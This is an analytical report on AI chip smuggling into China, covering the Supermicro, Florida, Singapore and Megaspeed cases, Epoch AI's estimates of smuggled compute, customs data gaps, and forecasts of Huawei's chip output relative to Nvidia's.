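Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. A judge moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, Fortune (2026) reported. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how much hardware reached China or whether Liaw took part.

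### An order in a Thai company's name

In October 2023 an American, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a Californian server maker for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. He certified that they weren't going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the seller found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on emails about its own purchase, and noticed that one person who was copied had a company in China. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user and couldn't.

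The sale fell through, and a second attempt in April 2024, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also failed. If the 600 controlled servers in the first order had held eight chips each, as is standard, the order would have supplied 4,800 chips.

Prosecutors charged three men by criminal complaint in March 2026, more than two years after the first order. They had until June to decide on formal charges (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). The complaints are accusations, and no chips are known to have reached China through these orders.

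### A front company in Florida

The Florida case is much smaller. Prosecutors allege that two men used a fake real estate company in Tampa to buy Nvidia chips and ship them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s, an older chip, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI counts these as 126 H100e, about a sixth of the remote access threshold. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one with ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one with 50 H200s. In May 2026 the government was seeking to confiscate the H200s, according to Gerut.

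The buyer in this case was in the United States. A sale between two American companies is not an export, so the seller did not need an export license and had less reason to ask questions. A license requirement for Malaysia would have applied only when the front company shipped the chips abroad, and a smuggler would not apply for a license.

A similar case has gone further in court. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s that a company called Hao Global diverted. According to a plea deal, the chips are believed to have reached China. This is one of the most reliable counts on record, but it equals only about 2% of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro scheme.

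### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over purchases of servers. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies and seized S$56 million in assets, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). The servers came from Dell and Supermicro, may have contained Nvidia chips, and went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Singapore brought 41 charges against a fifth person on 13 November over 917 servers, according to *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026).

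The case involves servers worth about $390 million. Epoch AI lists them as two sets of transactions, worth $250 million and $140 million, and estimates that together they held about 15,600 H100e.

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors are relying on an ordinary fraud law that carries up to 20 years in prison. They allege that the defendants lied to get the servers. They can win by proving the false statements, without proving that any server reached China, so a conviction might not establish where the chips went.

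### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, describes itself as an Nvidia cloud partner. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Its case is separate from the Singapore prosecution, and Epoch AI thinks it is not the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro indictment either.

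The suspicion rests mainly on the fact that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued hardware equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI, which quotes both figures, estimates that the missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to be recent models.

The missing chips are not necessarily in China. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, and Megaspeed may have sold some lawfully. Epoch AI therefore starts its range for the number diverted at zero.

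US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore's police opened their own in February 2025 without a request from any other country. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS then visited Megaspeed in Singapore on 24 June. Singapore's government learned of the US interest in the company through that visit, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026).

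In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences related to the company's declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information during the investigation and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

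In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List. They now need a license for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS presumes denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't state that diversion occurred. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

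Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, has questioned whether the listing covers foreign-made goods, because BIS left out the footnote it usually adds to cover them. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to have the better argument on AI chips, since its foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. The listing blocks new purchases, but the chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites are still there.

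### Three jobs a hub can do

A diversion hub is a country that diverted chips repeatedly pass through. Thailand and Malaysia each appear in at least three of these five cases, and Singapore in two. They don't all play the same role, since a country can supply the company named on the order, the ports and warehouses the chips pass through, or the data centers where a foreign customer rents the chips.

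| Case | Buyer on paper | Physical transit | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Southeast Asia, reportedly Thailand | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | None alleged |
| Order for 750 servers | Thailand | Thailand, as planned | None |
| Florida | United States | Malaysia and Thailand | None |
| Singapore prosecution | Singapore | Singapore and Malaysia | None alleged |
| Megaspeed | Singapore | Unproven | Malaysia |

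Posing as a buyer takes little more than a registered company. No server reached Thailand under the $170 million order, so Thai customs officers had nothing to find, and only the seller and the chipmaker could stop it. Shipping records and inspections become more useful once chips are moving, which is also when Malaysia's export permit applies.

Rented chips stay in the host country, so counting them doesn't show who uses them. If Megaspeed's audit accounts for all 136,000 chips, it will largely remove the suspicion of smuggling but won't show who rents them.

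Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore attracted smugglers mainly because most buyers there needed no US license until 19 November 2026. Exports to Vietnam already required one, so a smuggler using that route would have had to deceive BIS as well as the seller, or get the chips from the seller without a license.

These countries also have real demand for chips. An order for 10,000 chips would look strange in a country with no AI industry, but not in Malaysia, where data centers are booming. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the buyer in the Supermicro case had an even better explanation for its orders because it was helping to build Thailand's national AI infrastructure.

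Singapore is also a free port that charges no duty on most goods. Much of its trade is in goods bound for other countries, so a shipment that arrives and leaves again attracts little attention. The servers in the Megaspeed investigation passed through on their way to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market.

Local inspection was also weak. Malaysia did not require a permit to re-export American AI chips until July 2025, and Megaspeed agreed to the BIS visit voluntarily. Congress has provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, but not in Malaysia.

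Known cases give a biased picture of the routes, because investigators find the most smuggling where they look hardest. Speaking about controlled technology in general, David Rybicki, a K&L Gates lawyer who works on export cases, told Gerut that goods typically travel to Russia or China through third countries such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates or the Maldives. None of these countries appears in the five cases, which may mean that chip smugglers avoid them or haven't been caught there.

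### How the schemes came to light

Simple checks stopped the Thai order. Someone at the seller read the recipient list on an email, and someone at the chipmaker tried to confirm that the customer existed. Such checks work against a company with no real business, and they take little effort because they happen before delivery.

Checks on buyers work less well against an established customer with help from inside the seller, which is what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. The buyer was a real company, and one of the people accused of directing its orders sat on Supermicro's board. Physical inspections came months after $510 million of servers had allegedly left for China. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer before the charges became public, so the investigation may have limited further diversion.

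An inspection shows only where the chips are on that day. Epoch AI cites a Chinese broker whose $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Comparing an inventory with import records proved useful in Megaspeed's case, but Nvidia could do this only because it had access to Megaspeed's sites and could recognise its own products.

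Most of the evidence is spread across several countries. Singapore's police needed Supermicro's records to find out whether servers had left Malaysia, and they asked the US authorities for help from July 2025 onward. The ministry says the police have received little help. Supermicro says it has been responsive to Singapore and has cooperated fully with the US and Taiwan, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Singapore and the US investigated Megaspeed separately for months, and each held records the other could have used.

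Buyers in China also leave public records, because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often through regional resellers without an established Nvidia license. Public contracts are a good way to learn who sells to universities, but this tiny number doesn't measure private purchases, since a company that buys 10,000 chips has no reason to publish a tender.

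Rybicki also warned that most investigations take years. Prosecutors announced charges nearly two and a half years after the first Thai order, so a lack of cases about chips shipped in 2026 is almost no evidence of how many chips smugglers moved that year.

### Enforcement capacity and penalties

BIS has few people to cover every controlled product, from AI chips to missile parts. The Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Congress had already added $44 million to combat illicit exports of technology.

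People whom prosecutors can reach face severe penalties. Conspiring to violate the export control statute carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud conspiracies in the Supermicro case carry up to five years each. Companies can also face large fines. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

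That fine was twice the value of the goods. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler makes a gross profit of 50–100% of what the chips cost. A fine that size would cancel the profit on average only if the authorities caught roughly 25–50% of shipments and collected every fine in full. They are unlikely to collect much from a shell company, and a smuggler who stays abroad may never face a court. The threat of punishment works best against server makers, cloud companies and their managers, who have assets and careers to lose.

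Nvidia argues that smuggling is a poor way to build a large system because the company doesn't service or support diverted hardware. The lack of support should discourage a buyer who needs thousands of chips to work together for months, but it matters less to a buyer with a few servers. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case suggests that some large customers were willing to take the risk.

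BIS can add a company to the Entity List faster than the government can prosecute it, because BIS needs to show only a risk. Yet BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and before that it had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). During those 17 months, another supplier without its own "no sell" list could have sold chips to Megaspeed for use in Malaysia without a license, unless it had reason to suspect that they would go elsewhere.

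## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI found that public allegations of smuggling through 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Some of these allegations may be false or overstated, and the total leaves out smuggling that went unnoticed. In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to correct for both problems. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

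The median is about 3% of the world's compute at the time and about a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it doesn't overlap with the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains outside China (diversion), and the second starts with sellers inside China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

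### From known cases to a total

Two cases make up about 90% of the 282,000 H100e: Supermicro with 141,000 and Megaspeed with 111,000. The other ten add about 30,000.

Epoch AI discounts the two big cases separately. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall, with a range of 61–94%. A simplified version uses the middle of each range:

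| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, 50% of 111,000 | 56,000 |
| The other ten cases | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 192,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy discount | 154,000 |

The last step is to divide the known amount of smuggled compute by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that investigators and reporters have found. If they have found a quarter of it, the true total is four times the known amount.

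| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Of which undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.54 million | 1.39 million |
| 25% | 616,000 | 462,000 |
| 80% | 193,000 | 39,000 |

These results are close to those of Epoch AI's full diversion model, a simulation that draws random values from each range. Its median is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The total depends far more on the detection rate than on anything else. Lowering the rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight. Megaspeed is the most uncertain case, but at a 25% detection rate, the total ranges only from about 435,000 if none of its missing chips are counted to about 790,000 if all of them are.

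Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for other crimes, namely tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasonably expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because when the authorities catch a repeat offender, they also learn about earlier shipments.

The report also gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has 10–80% with a median of 25%, and a note has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. Using 60% as the upper limit would raise the lowest total in the simplified version from 193,000 to 257,000 but hardly change the middle estimate.

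One way to judge a detection rate is by the amount of undetected smuggling it implies. After discounts, the Supermicro case contributes about 85,000 H100e. A 25% rate implies undetected smuggling equal to five more cases of that size, and a 10% rate implies sixteen. Sixteen such cases would be hard to hide, since the buyer in the Supermicro case alone provided a twentieth of the company's revenue. A rate as low as 10% is more plausible if hundreds of small and medium-sized operations account for most of the smuggling.

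### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Grunewald and Fist (2025) used this approach in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The number of sellers comes from journalists. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and The New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. Each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips in a normal year.

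For 2024, the midpoints of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale, because the ranges are so wide) are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. But if sales volumes follow the usual skewed curve, a few very large vendors raise the average to about 2,700 chips, and 75 vendors would sell about 200,000. A typical total is closer to 120,000 if all vendors' sales rise and fall together, and closer to 200,000 if their sales are unrelated. Epoch AI assumes they are partly related.

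It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such vendors, while the rest go straight to companies that arrange their own smuggling. Dividing by 82% gives roughly 150,000 to 250,000 chips for 2024.

Epoch AI raised the upper limit on each vendor's sales for April to July 2025. The United States had just restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and Chinese companies needed a replacement. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of them. The resale model's median estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

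This method may count some chips twice. Grunewald and Fist note that most of the sellers journalists interviewed work with several distributors, so two vendors may each report selling the same chip. Vendors also have a reason to exaggerate their stock to attract buyers.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000. That is above the midpoint of the two medians (615,000), even though the lower estimate has more weight, because both models occasionally produce very large totals, and one such draw raises an average more than a very small draw lowers it.

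Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one model is often averaged with a lower one from the other. This narrowing would be justified if the two models' errors were unrelated, but five of the cases appear on both lists, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The real uncertainty range is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

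Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, though its own interval implies slightly less confidence, with a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist covered only 2024. ChinaTalk took their result as its starting point and added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI put all three sets of medians in the same units:

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e (90% interval) |
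|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

The estimates for 2024 differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes 67%, with the rest being older A100s that have about a third of the H100's computing power. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more chips than ChinaTalk does, and newer ones, with about half from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The number of chips accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the two estimates, and the newer models account for the rest.

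ChinaTalk's total for both years is 452,000 H100e. It counts each of the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e, although a third of them may have been A100s. Correcting for this would lower the total to about 415,000.

News of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. If one case can raise the median by 30%, an upper limit of 565,000 seems too low.

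The three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS one and all three rely on many of the same news reports. CNAS modeled two routes separately. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the order on to China.

Grunewald and Fist also made a rougher check by searching three Chinese websites. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips, so the total stock would be:

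57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

Some listings are probably fake, and large deals rarely appear on public websites. The result also measures stock on one date, while the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips covers a full year of smuggling. The listings support the view that the trade was large but can't confirm a particular total.

In October 2023, the two researchers estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high.

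### Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't rely on sellers or prosecutors. In September 2026, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has a reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs and less reason to hide it in China, where selling the chips is legal.

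The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the manufacturers' prices in Epoch AI's case list, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. It would buy fewer if the declared values included the smugglers' markup.

Several innocent explanations are possible:

- Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record the next destination they know of. If a factory in Malaysia sends servers to China through Singapore, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
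- Malaysia may leave goods that only pass through its free trade zones out of its export figures.
- The two customs offices may classify the same machine differently, for example as a server in China and as computer parts in Malaysia.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. These differences are normally small and couldn't explain a sixfold gap.

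The first explanation deserves the most attention because Malaysia does make servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Supermicro began shipping from a new plant there in late 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). The smuggling explanation also has a weakness, because if a smuggler moved a Taiwanese server through Malaysia and declared its origin honestly, China would normally record it as Taiwanese. Data on Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would help settle the question, since the innocent explanation works only if those exports are large enough to fill the gap.

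Malaysian customs has also found shipments that would produce this kind of gap. In October 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They had seized 72 more in June. If the 30 servers had left under that description, Malaysia's recorded server exports would not have included them.

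Smuggling probably explains part of the gap, but the share is unknown. The gap is also weak evidence about the detection rate, because prosecutors may already know about the missing servers. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* dates the suspected smuggling to between April 2024 and June 2025, which overlaps with the Supermicro scheme.

Counts based on records of individual shipments are much lower. C4ADS, the nonprofit that searched Chinese procurement contracts, also looked at shipments from 2022 to 2025 and found only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some may have been sent to Vietnam for testing, which is lawful. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate diversion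 because it counted only chips named in the documents.

### Restricted chips and Chinese models

In November 2026 a nonprofit called Unemployment Labs reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had used restricted Blackwell chips to create six recent models.

The method works because a developer fills a model with random numbers before training begins. Nvidia's software divides this job among the chip's processing units, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many units the chip has. The H100 and its close variants have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some of the original numbers remain almost unchanged after training, and the researchers searched for the chip layout that would reproduce them.

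The evidence for the method is good. It gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. For one DeepSeek model, a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 rows of numbers and an H100 failed to do so, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. But Soha adds that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

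A link between a Chinese AI model and Nvidia Blackwell chips is weak evidence of smuggling, because the developer could have rented the chips in Malaysia. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the researchers say their finding doesn't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. The finding also identifies only the chips that generated a model's initial weights, and the developer could have trained the model on other chips.

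The quantities are small too. The researchers estimate that two of the models each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, although they aren't confident in these figures. If one developer had smuggled 5,000 Blackwell chips, the chips would provide about 12,500 H100e, or 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Cases reported since April

The Information reported a larger allegation, that a network of companies moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips (H100s, H200s and some A100s) into China. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The network reportedly included Megaspeed, but its count may overlap little with Epoch AI's list because most of Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be Blackwells.

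If smugglers moved these chips before the end of 2025, the chips were probably among the 462,000 H100e that the calculation already treated as undetected. Adding them to the known cases, after the 80% accuracy discount, would then raise the known total from 154,000 to about 346,000 H100e and the detection rate from 25% to 56%, but the estimated total would stay at 616,000. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the new known total by 25% again, which would give nearly 1.4 million.

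If the allegation is true, it makes the bottom of Epoch AI's interval less likely, because the known cases alone would exceed 290,000 H100e, but it doesn't make 1.6 million more likely. Until someone verifies the allegation, 660,000 remains a reasonable central estimate for the end of 2025. Applying that estimate to 2026 would be risky, because the authorities have since disrupted several large schemes.

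The most direct recent evidence concerns one rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the required export permits and the customer's signed promise not to resell the rack to a restricted destination.

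Investigators could also use serial numbers to estimate the detection rate instead of guessing it. With the numbers from a representative sample of smuggled chips in China, they could check how many came from schemes they already knew about. If a quarter did, the detection rate would be about 25%. Nvidia and the server makers have the sales records needed for this check, but it would be very hard for anyone outside China to collect the sample.

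## China's own chips and data centers

Smuggled chips are only part of the compute inside China. Chinese companies also use chips designed by Huawei and other domestic firms, and foreign chips they bought legally. The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can inspect these chips and cut their power. It also decides which chips may enter the country, so it makes sense to assess China's compute as a separate pool under a different government.

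### Where China's compute comes from

An estimate based on China's 10% share of world compute put its total at 4 million H100e at the end of September 2026, with a range of 2.8 million to 6 million. Adding up China's sources of compute gives a lower total. The figures below are rough calculations from published estimates.

| Source | H100e in China, end of September 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
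| Chinese-designed chips | 1.5 million (1–2 million) | How many chips Huawei makes |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | How much smuggling went undetected |
| Foreign chips sold lawfully before 2026 | About 600,000 | Absorbs the errors in the other rows |
| Licensed H200s on the mainland | Tens of thousands (under 200,000) | Deliveries are not public |
| Total | About 2.8 million | |

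Most of the Chinese-designed chips are Huawei's Ascend chips. The production figures in Epoch AI's September 2026 report on Huawei add up to about 580,000 H100e from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Three-quarters of the report's forecast for 2026 adds another 660,000. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of China's AI compute output, which brings the total for all Chinese designers to about 1.5 million.

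The figure for older lawful sales comes from subtraction. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million H100e. Removing the smuggled and Chinese-designed chips leaves about 600,000 H100e, mainly from weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

The total of 2.8 million leaves out any chips smuggled in 2026 and about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips that, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, are in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same processing speed as an H100, though its memory is better. Including the Hong Kong chips raises the total to 3.4 million, close to the Institute for Progress's 3.6 million.

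The roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad should be counted separately, because other governments can cut it off. Before the remote access rule, the institute forecast that by the end of 2027 rented compute would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If the rule works, China will depend more on its own chips and on licensed imports.

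### What Huawei makes in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power. Its total would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei's output is at the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

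The supply of memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Chinese firms, mainly Huawei, bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has also designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that does not use HBM.

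| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by each chip's speed, and its sum matches the 880,000 apart from rounding. Chinese HBM supports only about 14% of the compute. The smuggled share is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI infers it from jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls it "highly speculative", but doubling it would add only 40,000 H100e.

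Earlier estimates of Huawei's output were too low. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire tested a deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000 for Huawei alone, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025. Huawei may not keep beating forecasts, because much of its production used foreign parts that it can't easily replace. A teardown of the 910C found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea.

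### Why the share could be 1% in 2028

Epoch AI's best-known forecast is that Huawei's output could be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. This forecast counts only chips with Chinese HBM, so it is not a decline from the 4% for 2026, which includes chips with every kind of memory. For chips with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028, growing from roughly 120,000 H100e to nearly 1 million.

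The forecast starts with the silicon wafers that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devotes to HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects these to rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that Huawei gets all the HBM made by XMC, a smaller supplier, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

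The gap with Nvidia is the product of two ratios, namely how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In this forecast, China's memory makers catch up considerably, but Nvidia's processors improve so much that Huawei gains only a factor of two. By 2028, weak processors hold Huawei back nearly as much as scarce memory does.

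The processors are weak partly because SMIC, the foundry that makes them, can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC can. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Denser transistors should contribute only about 20%, so most of the gain must come from bigger pieces of silicon or more of them in each package. Both make defects more costly. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will perform close to the level of the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

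McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 by multiplying chip counts by performance. In his central case, Huawei's output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2027, and doubling Huawei's production raises the 2027 figure to only 2%. Both forecasts use the two companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth often matters more than raw computing speed when a model is answering users. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2028 output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be 3.2% of Nvidia's on this measure.

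### Reasons the forecast may be too low

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that comparing single chips misses this strategy. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 chips, against 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and plans one with 8,192. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best with large systems. But in the 8,192-chip system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well this works. Linking chips helps a job use more of their speed, but it doesn't increase the number of chips available.

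Software is another weak point that could improve. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete the run and went back to Nvidia. There have been signs of progress since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to power training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those were 910Cs, they would amount to about 38,000 H100e. Better software would make the existing chips more useful, but H100e figures wouldn't reflect the improvement.

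China's plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate, and subsidies can keep a factory running even when many of its chips don't work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's on a similar process. Neither cheap power nor subsidies can relieve a memory shortage quickly, but subsidies could help China build memory plants faster.

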